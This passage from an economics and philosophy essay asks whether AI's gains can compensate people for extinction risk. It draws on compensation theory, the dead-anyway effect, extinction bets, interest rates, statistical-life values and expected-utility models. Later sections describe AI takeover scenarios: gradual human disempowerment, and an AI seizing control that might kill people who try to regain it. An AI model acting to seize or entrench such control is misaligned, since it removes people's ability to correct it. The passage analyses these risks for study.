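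Part of Broome's argument still applies. He says that if it is wrong to exploit ignorance that we could remove by opening a box, it is also wrong to exploit ignorance that we could remove by further research. For AI, the closest equivalent to opening the box is finding out whether a system is safe before building it. In the terms of the earlier table, existing life has a value of 1 and AI's gains are *b*. If people had a perfect test and built AI only if it passed, their expected utility would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 + *b*), or 1 + 0.9*b*. Building without the test gives 0.9 + 0.9*b*. The test is therefore worth 0.1, a tenth of the value of all existing life, to people who would otherwise have built AI without it, however large *b* is. Real tests are imperfect and take time, during which people go without the gains. But a developer cannot justify skipping a quick and reliable test by pointing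 to the size of the gains.

The disanalogy also weakens what Endörfer can say about extinction. He thinks that when nothing can compensate the victims, ex post contractualists should forbid a practice only if the probability that someone will suffer the harm is reasonably close to one. A 10 per cent risk of extinction is well below that threshold, so on his view they may discount the harm by its probability, although they disagree about how.

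However, he also describes the threshold in a way that gives the opposite answer. Endörfer says that if *n* people face equal risks, we should expect a harm when each person's risk is roughly 1/*n*, and he treats this as equivalent to saying that someone will almost certainly suffer it. Even when the risks are independent, the two differ, since a risk of 1/*n* each gives only about a 63 per cent chance of at least one victim. The difference is much larger for extinction. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, each of eight billion people faces a risk 800 million times 1/*n*, but the chance of any victims is still only 10 per cent. Endörfer was writing about routine activities like flying, for which the difference matters much less. His paper does not settle which threshold to use for a single risk that everyone shares.

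Even if the lower probability of victims puts extinction below the threshold, each person still faces a large risk. Ex ante contractualists allow flights because a one-in-a-million risk of injury is a small burden. A one-in-ten risk of death is 100,000 times as high, and death is a worse harm than injury. AI might also kill some people in non-catastrophe worlds, for example through accidents or medical errors. It could be nearly certain in advance that some people would die in these ways, and Broome's and Endörfer's arguments would apply in full to those deaths.

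We could avoid asking whether there will be victims by saying that the risk itself calls for compensation. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend such a theory, which they take from McCarthy. On this theory, someone who exposes another person to a one-in-ten risk of losing $100 owes them something whether or not the loss occurs. The person who imposed the risk can pay $10 at once or guarantee to pay $100 if the loss occurs. Either way, the other person's prospects are as good as before.

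A guarantee of compensation if harm occurs is little use when the harm is death. In one of Handfield and Pisciotta's examples, scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she develops the cancer and she does, no award is likely to be enough. The scientists might do better to pay her immediately the amount she would have accepted to take the risk.

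If compensation only has to restore a person's prospects, a benefit that Jones could enjoy only if she escaped the cancer would also count, provided it was large enough. By this standard, AI's gains could compensate people for bearing a risk of extinction, but not for extinction itself.

### Heirs, insurers and the dead-anyway effect

Broome arrived at an infinite cost by assuming that the victim dies at once and cannot leave money to anyone. People usually can leave money. Someone who dies in an accident may pass on a house and savings to their children, an insurer may pay the family, and a court may order the company responsible to pay them too. None of this helps the dead person directly, but many parents care a great deal about their children's future and would mind a risk of death less if they knew that someone would provide for their children.

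Whether money is worth anything after death also affects how much people will pay to stay alive. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a *dead-anyway effect*, in which someone who is likely to die has less reason to hold on to money because they probably won't live to spend it. A person with a fatal disease may therefore rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

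In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, a rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, though people tend to think removing the only bullet is more valuable. Both removals lower the probability of death by 1/6, but a player with three bullets left still has a one-in-two chance of dying, in which case they won't miss the money. For someone with the wealth and values in the earlier payment table, Porat and Tabbach's formula gives about $1.67 million to remove one of four bullets and $830,000 to remove the only one.

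The effect arises only if people value money less if they die than if they survive. But Pratt and Zeckhauser note that someone whose family depends on their income may value money more if they die, which is one reason to buy life insurance.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that the effect also depends on people being unable to trade money between the state in which they live and the state in which they die. An annuity is such a trade. Suppose 1,000 people with no heirs each put $1,000 into a pool that the survivors will share at the end of the year. If 100 die, the other 900 receive about $1,111 each. Everyone gives up money they could not use if they died, in return for more money if they live.

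Breyer and Felder find that when everyone can buy fairly priced annuities, the dead-anyway effect no longer explains what people will pay for safety. People without heirs will still pay more when their risk is higher, because annuities pay each survivor more when fewer people survive. Someone who expects to be richer if they live can spend more to stay alive.

The result can reverse for people with heirs. Someone whose main asset is their future earnings would leave their family poor by dying. If they cannot buy life insurance, a higher risk of death gives them more reason to keep money for the family and less reason to spend it on safety. The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study in which people mostly offered more for a reduction in risk when their starting risk was smaller, the opposite of what the dead-anyway effect predicts.

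Annuities and life insurance depend on some people dying while others live, which does not happen in an extinction. Suppose the 1,000 people in the pool face a 10 per cent chance that all of them die and a 90 per cent chance that none of them does. If they live, each gets only their $1,000 back, because nobody has died and left a share to the others. Life insurance would not help either, since there would be no family to collect the money and no insurer to pay it. Breyer and Felder's reply therefore cannot remove the dead-anyway effect for extinction risk, although the effect is fairly small at a 10 per cent risk. On their formula for people with no insurance and no heirs, it raises the value of a small gain in safety by about 11 per cent.

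### Reverse insurance

Porat and Tabbach argue that people who cannot use their money after death spend too much on staying alive. In their example, a seriously ill man has $4 million, no family and a 40 per cent chance of survival. An operation costing $500,000 would raise this to 50 per cent. He would still have a 50 per cent chance of dying, in which case he would have no use for the money, so the operation's expected cost to him is only $250,000. For society the cost is the full $500,000, because someone else could use the money if he died without spending it.

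He also counts the pleasure of spending the rest of his money if he lives, which society should ignore because other people will spend that money if he dies. His life in itself is worth $1 million to him, so Porat and Tabbach conclude that the operation, which improves his chance of survival by ten percentage points, is worth $100,000 to society. The man himself would pay up to $1 million for it. They leave out what his friends or anyone else would give to keep him alive, which could change the result.

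They suggest a contract that would remove the conflict. Under *reverse insurance*, a company would receive the man's wealth if he died and pay him if he lived. Without the operation, the company has a 60 per cent chance of receiving $4 million, which is worth $2.4 million on average. It can therefore afford to pay him $6 million if he survives, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening. His expected utility, measured in dollars, rises from $2 million (40 per cent of $5 million) to $4.4 million (40 per cent of $11 million).

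The contract also changes what he would pay for the operation, because the company's payment depends on how much it expects to inherit. If the operation cost $100,000, he would have $3.9 million left and an even chance of living, so the company could afford to pay him another $3.9 million if he survived. His expected utility would be half of $8.8 million, which is again $4.4 million. He would be indifferent at that price and would refuse to pay more. Porat and Tabbach admit that such contracts would be hard to run, since the man would be tempted to spend the inheritance before the company could collect it, but annuities and reverse mortgages already do something similar.

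Reverse insurance works because the company still exists after the man dies and can use or sell what he leaves. Nobody could offer the same contract to humanity as a whole. The company would have to pay people in the non-catastrophe worlds for everything left behind in the worlds where everyone died. It would have no owners, staff or customers in those worlds, so it would pay nothing for that property.

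### When nobody inherits

Porat and Tabbach criticize Pratt and Zeckhauser for implicitly assuming that a person's wealth disappears when they die, although other people can go on using it. In the case of extinction, that assumption would be nearly true. Houses and factories might still be standing, and AI systems might use them, but no humans would be left to do so, and wealth would lose its value to society as well as to its owners.

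This affects how much to spend on safety. Suppose that everyone has the wealth and values of the man in the example, and that a precaution would eliminate a 10 per cent risk of death. If the risk came from separate accidents, survivors would inherit what the victims left. By Porat and Tabbach's reasoning, the precaution would then protect only the $1 million value of life itself, and would be worth 10 per cent of that, or $100,000 per person. If the risk were extinction, no one would survive to inherit. The precaution would also protect the use of the wealth, so it would be worth 10 per cent of $5 million, or $500,000 per person. The fivefold difference depends on the man's figures, but any wealth that people could otherwise pass on would make the precaution worth more against extinction than against separate accidents. Someone who spends heavily to save their own life may be using up money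 that others could have enjoyed, but not if everyone would otherwise die together.

Extinction would also remove the developer, its insurer and any court that could make either of them pay, which is a problem for rules that rely on liability to make AI companies careful. After a permanent loss of human control, people might still be alive to receive payments, but they might have no power to enforce them.

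Extinction would make one of Broome's two simplifying assumptions true for everybody, because nobody could leave money to anyone. It might not make the other true, because years could pass between the decision to build advanced AI and the catastrophe, and people could spend any money they received in that time.

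## Whether any gains reach people in catastrophe worlds

People might receive money before a catastrophe, or survive it and collect something afterwards. Both possibilities count against the argument's first premise, that people receive the gains only in non-catastrophe worlds.

### Bets on the end of the world

People who bet on extinction have had to find a way to pay someone who expects to die. In most bets, the loser pays once the result is clear. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), for example, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that US output per person will grow at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other stake $240,000 that it will not. The losers can pay afterwards, as long as both sides are still alive.

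A pessimist who bets on extinction can't collect after it happens, so the money has to come first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes a bet that works this way. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, paid him $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) sums up the arrangement as "The optimist prepays the pessimist" and announces a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date.

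Yudkowsky received the $100 up front, so he has it even if AI later kills him, and he owes the $200 only if people survive. Suppose he would normally value $100 in 2017 the same as $147 in 2030, which is what it would grow to at 3 per cent a year above inflation. The terms are then fair if he thinks there is about a 27 per cent chance that he will never have to repay, because a 73 per cent chance of paying $200 costs him about $147 on average.

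But if a bank would lend to him at 3 per cent, he should borrow from the bank, however likely he thinks extinction is. The bank could not collect after an extinction either, and if the world survived he would owe $147 rather than $200. Caplan, looking at it from the lender's side, similarly calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) stay below 5.5 per cent, since at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without betting. Colbourn's terms amount to borrowing at more than 18 per cent a year.

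A pessimist who wants money now may find no better offer than a bet. In the online discussion of another bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a commenter asked whether cheaper loans were available, and someone replied that the only ones on offer required cryptocurrency as collateral and cost about 10 per cent. Another commenter warned against locking up twice the sum received, and more as collateral, to have some money to spend now. Advance payment helps a pessimist only if they are free to spend it, and someone who sets aside $20,000 to receive $10,000 has less to spend before the catastrophe than if they had never made the bet.

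Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and thinks pessimists would do so if they took their view seriously. That may be a fair criticism of someone who is nearly certain of doom and can find a willing lender. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent still has, by their own estimate, a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the loan.

### Interest rates and expected catastrophe

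Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates would rise if many people expected AI either to cause extinction or to make everyone much richer. In both cases, more people would want to borrow and fewer would want to save, because they would expect to be dead later or rich enough that extra money would matter less.

The simplest version of the theory is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

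*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, growth is 2 per cent, *γ* is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. A 10 per cent risk of extinction over ten years adds about 1 percentage point, raising the rate to about 4 per cent. If people instead expected no extinction and were certain of 30 per cent yearly growth, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for successful transformative AI, the rate would be 31 per cent.

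Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Their later paper adds evidence that expected growth raises real rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries.

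Real rates have since risen. The US government's ten-year real rate was 2.92 per cent on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September 2026 was in real rates, not expected inflation. A Reuters columnist suggests that bond investors may at last be responding to AI, but attributes this to higher productivity and enormous capital spending, not fear of extinction.

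Studies of how markets react to AI news mostly find the opposite of what the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was clearest around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus moving their predicted date for general AI earlier.

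Under a simple model with *γ* equal to 2, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, with extreme outcomes including both extinction and an end to scarcity. Either change would be a surprising response to news that AI was advancing faster than expected.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether beliefs about these extreme outcomes could explain the whole movement. Neither an ordinary bond nor an inflation-linked bond has any value to someone who is dead or already has everything they could want. If investors had changed only their estimate of the chance of such an outcome, the two bonds' prices would have moved in proportion. At long maturities they did not, so something else must have changed too.

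Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail after temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of the US rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

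Rates might also fall even if investors expect AI to bring rapid growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if the owners of risky assets receive most of the gains, because the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may then expect to become poorer and save more.

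We therefore can't learn much from interest rates about whether investors expect a 10 per cent risk of extinction. By the formula above, such a risk would raise rates by about one percentage point, which is no larger than the rise that Christensen and Rudebusch are still trying to explain.

The theory is more useful for showing that not everyone can be paid in advance. Interest rates would rise because people could not all bring their spending forward at once. Yudkowsky can spend Caplan's $100 only because Caplan doesn't, and if everyone wanted to borrow as Yudkowsky did, nobody would lend.

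### Paying everyone in advance

The gains that AI might bring in 2040 do not exist yet, so nobody can hand them out today. If a developer sold shares in its future profits and gave the money away, the recipients would spend it on food, holidays and medical care that people produce now, and the investors would have to consume less. A government that printed the money instead would mostly raise prices. Society could consume more for a while by investing less and letting its roads and factories wear out, but that would only use up what people had already built.

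We can work out how large the payment would have to be from the figure that governments use to value safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call the $10 million the *value of a statistical life*, which is not the amount anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

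At that rate, a 10 per cent risk of death calls for a payment of $1 million per person, or $340 trillion for about 340 million Americans. The consulting firm RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows* put the US economy at $30 trillion a year, based on figures for the third quarter of 2025. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent before adjusting for inflation in the third quarter of 2026. If annual output is now about $32 trillion, the advance payment would take more than ten years of output. A 1 per cent risk would call for $100,000 each, or $34 trillion, which is still slightly more than a year's output.

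US agencies now use figures above $10 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

| Value of a statistical life | Payment per person for a 10% risk | US total for a 10% risk | Years of US output | US total for a 1% risk | Years of US output |
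|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | $660,000 | $224 trillion | 7.0 | $22 trillion | 0.7 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $340 trillion | 10.6 | $34 trillion | 1.1 |
| $14.1 million | $1.41 million | $479 trillion | 15.0 | $48 trillion | 1.5 |
| $21.5 million | $2.15 million | $731 trillion | 22.8 | $73 trillion | 2.3 |

These totals are probably too low, because economists estimate such values from small risks. A 10 per cent risk is 10,000 times as large as the one in the EPA's example. Porat and Tabbach's formula raises the payment only from $1 million to about $1.1 million, but it assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the person receiving it. In practice, someone's first $100,000 might pay off their debts, while their tenth $100,000 would make much less difference. Some people might not accept a 10 per cent risk of death for any sum. The totals also leave out everyone outside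 the United States, who would face the same risk.

Advance payment is much more practical when the risk is small. At the $10 million value, a one-in-10,000 risk would require $1,000 per person, or $340 billion in total. That is about 1 per cent of annual output, which a rich country could afford.

Even a payment that persuaded people to accept the risk would not compensate them for the catastrophe. Suppose someone would otherwise live for another 40 years, but AI kills them after ten. For them to be no worse off, those ten years would have to be four times as good as ordinary ones. Money paid in advance reaches people in catastrophe worlds, but today's economy limits how much it can do for them, however productive AI might later become.

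### Gains that people already have

Some of AI's benefits have already arrived, so people receive them even in worlds where a catastrophe follows. Suppose an existing AI system helps a doctor find a cancer early, and the patient lives another ten years as a result. If a more powerful system later kills everyone, the patient has still had those ten years.

However, the patient would have had the same ten years if nobody had built the later system. In the earlier table, such gains belong to the value of existing life, which is 1, not to *b*, the extra value that the next step would add. They may show that building the existing system was a good decision, but they don't support a developer's case for building a riskier one.

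If anything, gains people already have make the next risk harder to justify. To offset a 10 per cent risk of extinction, success must improve life by at least a ninth. If existing AI has already made life 10 per cent better, people have 10 per cent more to lose, so the improvement must also be 10 per cent larger.

The two kinds of gain are sometimes hard to separate. Investors may be subsidizing AI services today because they hope to profit from much more powerful systems later, so a halt could make existing tools more expensive. A dangerous system might also do a lot of good before it did any harm. Suppose people have 40 years left to live, and a new system makes each year 50% better but kills everyone after four years. They would receive a tenth of the gain they had hoped for and lose the other 36 years.

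### Partial catastrophes and insolvent payers

Suppose an AI-designed disease kills one American in ten and leaves the rest in control of their country. This is not a catastrophe world as the term is used here, because the survivors can still shape their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly does not count a disaster as existential if the survivors keep, or can recover, some meaningful control over their lives and enough capacity to rebuild.

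The survivors could receive gains from AI in the same world as the harm, so the first premise does not apply to them. But they would have difficulty finding anyone able to pay. At $10 million per death, 34 million deaths come to $340 trillion. This equals the advance payment for a 10 per cent risk, but it would be due after a disaster that had also damaged the economy.

At $10 million per death, a company with $1 trillion in assets could pay for 100,000 deaths if it could sell those assets at their value before the disaster. It probably could not, because much of an AI company's value depends on the profits investors expect from its products, and they would expect much less from a product that had just killed millions of people. The government could tax survivors who had lost little to help those who had lost a lot, but the money would come from other victims of the same disaster.

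Smaller disasters are easier to compensate. A thousand deaths would come to $10 billion, which a large company might be able to pay. If people went on using AI safely after a disaster, later gains from AI could also pay for some of the damage. Compensation for a partial catastrophe therefore depends on how large the losses are and whether the payer is still solvent.

In a worse case, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a functioning civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki call this irreversible civilizational collapse and treat it as a separate kind of existential catastrophe. The survivors would probably get no cheap goods or new medicines, because nobody could make them. The first premise is almost exactly true in this case, even though many people might still be alive.

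### Losing power while the payments continue

The remaining kind of catastrophe that Sienicki and Sienicki describe is *permanent human disempowerment*, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it. They note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. Disempowerment also need not begin with a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call the slow version *gradual disempowerment* in their 2025 paper of that name.

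Suppose companies replace their workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments come to rely on it for advice, administration and policing. Each step may make people richer. But people without jobs cannot strike, and a government that raises its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' goodwill less. Machines might also obey orders to fire on a crowd, which human police officers sometimes refuse to do. People could keep voting for years after their votes stopped making much difference.

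Handing over work to AI does not by itself disempower people. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They lose power permanently only when none of these offers a realistic way to regain it.

The premise that gains arrive only in non-catastrophe worlds fits badly when people lose control gradually, because the gains arrive during that loss and may be the reason people go along with it. Everyone could receive a universal high income on time for years, and perhaps nobody could tell during that time whether they were living in a catastrophe world.

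The problem is that the payments could stop. A legal right to an income is valuable because its holder can take the government to court or help vote it out of office. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would not solve the problem, since shareholders also depend on courts that can enforce their orders. Without these powers, people would be relying on the continued goodwill of whoever or whatever was in charge. If the payments had a 2 per cent chance of ending for good each year, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

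### A takeover that leaves people well off

An AI system might also seize control suddenly and let people live. Keeping eight billion people in comfort might take only a tiny fraction of the resources available to a superintelligence, so even a slight concern for them could be enough. But people might try to take back control or build a rival system, which would give the AI a reason to kill them. An AI that did not care about people at all would have no reason to spare any resources for them, and it might kill them as a side effect of using the Earth's land and energy for something else.

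If such a takeover happened before 2030, Yudkowsky would lose his bet with Caplan and owe him $200, because they agreed that Caplan wins if ordinary humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yet Yudkowsky might regard that world as almost as great a loss as extinction, since he says in the bet's terms that he actually cares about the "cosmic endowment", meaning the resources of the wider universe.

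AI's gains could compensate the survivors of a takeover. Suppose that, on a scale where their existing lives are worth 1, the abundance AI produces is worth 0.5 to them and the control they lost was worth 0.3. Their lives are then worth 1.2, so they are better off than if nobody had built the AI. This is full compensation by Nozick's standard, and like a fire insurance payout, it arrives in the world where the loss occurs. If the lost control was worth 0.7, their lives are worth only 0.8 and the abundance does not fully compensate them.

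The first premise therefore holds exactly only for extinction, and only for gains that would have come after it. This matters for any estimate that combines extinction and loss of control in a single probability. Suppose a 10 per cent risk consists of a 6 per cent risk of extinction and a 4 per cent risk of a takeover that leaves people with lives worth 1.2. If success would make life worth 1.5, the expected utility of building AI is about 1.40, compared with 1.35 if the whole 10 per cent were extinction.

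It is hard to put a figure on the lost control, though. Imagine the homeowner's neighbour takes the deeds to the house, but lets the homeowner stay and pays them $50,000 a year. The homeowner lives in the same house as before and has much more money. But the neighbour can stop the payments or evict the homeowner at any time, and the homeowner can't appeal to anyone, sell the house or leave it to their children.

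People under a generous AI would depend on it for everything they had. They could not correct it if it was wrong about what was good for them, or choose a different kind of future if they later wanted one. Their children and grandchildren would inherit this arrangement without having had a chance to refuse it.

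## What expected-benefit calculations count and what they can conceal

Most of what people hope to gain from advanced AI would reach them only if AI did not kill them first. A correct expected-utility calculation already accounts for this by multiplying the gain by the chance of surviving to enjoy it.

As before, let existing life have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and let successful AI add *b*. If *p* is the probability that AI kills everyone, building it has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*). Building is better than not building only if

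(1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) > 1, which is the same as (1 − *p*)*b* > *p*.

In the second version, the left side is the gain, *b*, multiplied by the chance of surviving. The right side is the value of existing life, set at 1, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The *break-even risk*, at which the two choices are equally good, is *b*/(1 + *b*).

| Gain from successful AI (*b*) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
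| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 1/9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

If success would double the value of life, a risk of up to 50 per cent would be worth taking. A 90 per cent risk would be worth taking only if life became at least ten times as good.

Opponents of AI can also mistakenly discount the gain twice. Multiplying it by 1 − *p* already accounts for the chance that people die and cannot enjoy it.

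The formula assumes that life without advanced AI would stay as it is. If life would improve by *a* anyway, the break-even risk is 1 − (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*). Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1, with *b* at 0.5, lowers the break-even risk from 33 to 27 per cent.

### A $20,000 dividend

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. He gets this by dividing a $10 million value of a statistical life by the 40 more years a 40-year-old might live. That is about six times the $40,000 he says an average American consumes in a year.

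Suppose a government promises everyone $20,000 a year from the profits of AI, and building the AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. For each year that a person would otherwise have lived, the expected gain is 0.9 × $20,000, or $18,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × $250,000, or $25,000, so the dividend is too small to offset the risk. In the formula, *b* is 20,000/250,000, or 0.08, which would justify a risk of at most 7.4 per cent.

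The simplest way to make a bad gamble like this look good is to quote the dividend as if people were certain to get it. Even then, the $20,000 dividend would be less than the $25,000 expected loss. But a $26,000 dividend would appear to outweigh that loss, although its expected value is only $23,400.

A more serious mistake is to count extinction only as missing out on the dividend, and to leave out the loss of the $250,000 a year that people already had. The comparison is then between an expected gain of $18,000 and nothing, so building AI looks worthwhile. It would look worthwhile even at a 99 per cent risk of extinction, because a 1 per cent chance of $20,000 is still worth $200.

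A company's financial forecasts can easily treat human extinction as no worse than losing to a competitor and going out of business, because its shares are worth nothing in either case. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that value outcomes this way. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe destroys every company's stake. Gan leaves out losses to anyone else, which is reasonable in a model of how companies behave but would not be in a measure of social welfare.

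In Gan's main scenario, an illustration and not a forecast, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent. So even companies that saw extinction as no worse than losing the prize could want to go much more slowly, provided their competitors did the same.

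Each extra dollar is also worth less than the last. If every dollar were worth the same, a dividend of about $27,800 would justify the 10 per cent risk. But with one of the utility functions that Jones uses, the dividend would have to be $80,000.

Growth forecasts can mislead by describing only the outcomes in which people survive. In Jones's model, 40 years of 10 per cent growth make people 55 times as rich. But if AI also carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, there is only a 67 per cent chance that anyone will be alive at the end of those 40 years.

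The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, has a formula for social welfare that keeps growth and survival apart:

*W* = E ∫ e^(−*ρt*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

E is the expected value, *u*(*c*ₜ) is the utility of consumption *c*ₜ at time *t*, and *ρ* is the discount rate. *S*ₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A growth forecast gives only *c*ₜ, and anyone who leaves out *S*ₜ is assuming that it is always 1.

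*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) applies a similar adjustment to one person. It multiplies next year's utility by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), where *m* is the person's yearly chance of an individual death and *M* is their yearly chance of dying in an extinction. If both are 1 per cent, next year counts for about 98 per cent as much as this year, before any allowance for impatience.

Forecasts of extinction risk may also be too low. Metaculus awards points for accurate predictions, and *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that forecasters can safely predict humanity's survival, because if they are wrong, no one will be alive to care about the points.

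### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024; working paper 2023) avoids these mistakes. But Jones's answers still range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting almost none, depending mainly on what he assumes about the value of extra consumption.

Jones uses a standard utility function,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where *c* is consumption and *γ* is the *curvature*, the same measure of how quickly extra money loses its value that appeared in the formula for interest rates. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if the curvature is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. When the curvature is exactly 1, the formula does not work and the logarithm of consumption takes its place.

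The constant *ū* sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. If consumption *c* is 1 today, utility is 6 + ln *c* for a curvature of 1, 7 − 1/*c* for a curvature of 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) for a curvature of 3. All three equal 6 today.

In the simpler of his two models, people decide how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He simplifies the mathematics by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

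Running the AI for another year increases consumption by 10 per cent and reduces the value of being alive by 1 per cent. It is worth doing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Today the multiple is only six, but it rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less to them.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
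|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the curvature is 1, people must become 55 times as rich before life is worth ten times consumption, but if it is 2, they need to become only 57 per cent richer.

If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop using the AI once life is worth five times consumption. It is already worth six, so under all three curvatures they should never turn the AI on. With a curvature of 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

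The model also assumes no growth unless the AI is running. An online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. In one case this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth using. The change matters less when AI would bring very fast growth, because survivors would already be so rich that another 2 per cent a year would hardly help them.

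### The most that wealth can justify

Jones's other model is closer to the choice in the original table. In it, people decide once whether to build AI. If they build it, it either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow faster from then on.

Assume at first that consumption would stay at today's level without AI, and that the curvature is 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so utility today is 6. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, AI is worth building only if 0.9 × (7 − 1/*c*) is at least 6. This means 1/*c* can be at most a third, so consumption must at least triple. The $80,000 dividend is the amount needed to triple a person's consumption from $40,000 to $120,000.

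Utility, 7 − 1/*c*, stays below 7 however rich people become. Even infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7, which by the break-even formula justifies a risk of one in seven, or 14.3 per cent. No amount of wealth justifies a larger risk. The table shows the multiple of today's consumption needed to make each risk worth taking.

| Risk of extinction | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
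|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3 | no amount |
| 14% | 2.66 | 43 | no amount |
| 20% | 4.5 | no amount | no amount |
| 50% | 403 | no amount | no amount |

The choice of curvature for the utility function hardly matters at a 1 per cent extinction risk, but at 10 per cent it determines whether people would need to become twice or three times as rich to offset the risk, or whether no amount of money would be enough.

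With a curvature of 1, utility has no ceiling because it rises with the logarithm of consumption. Justifying a 50 per cent risk of extinction would take a 403-fold increase in consumption, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists generally prefer a curvature above 1.

The ceiling is lower in Jones's full model because consumption grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI. Jones also discounts future utility at 2 per cent a year, and half of that rate reflects the chance that any given person will die.

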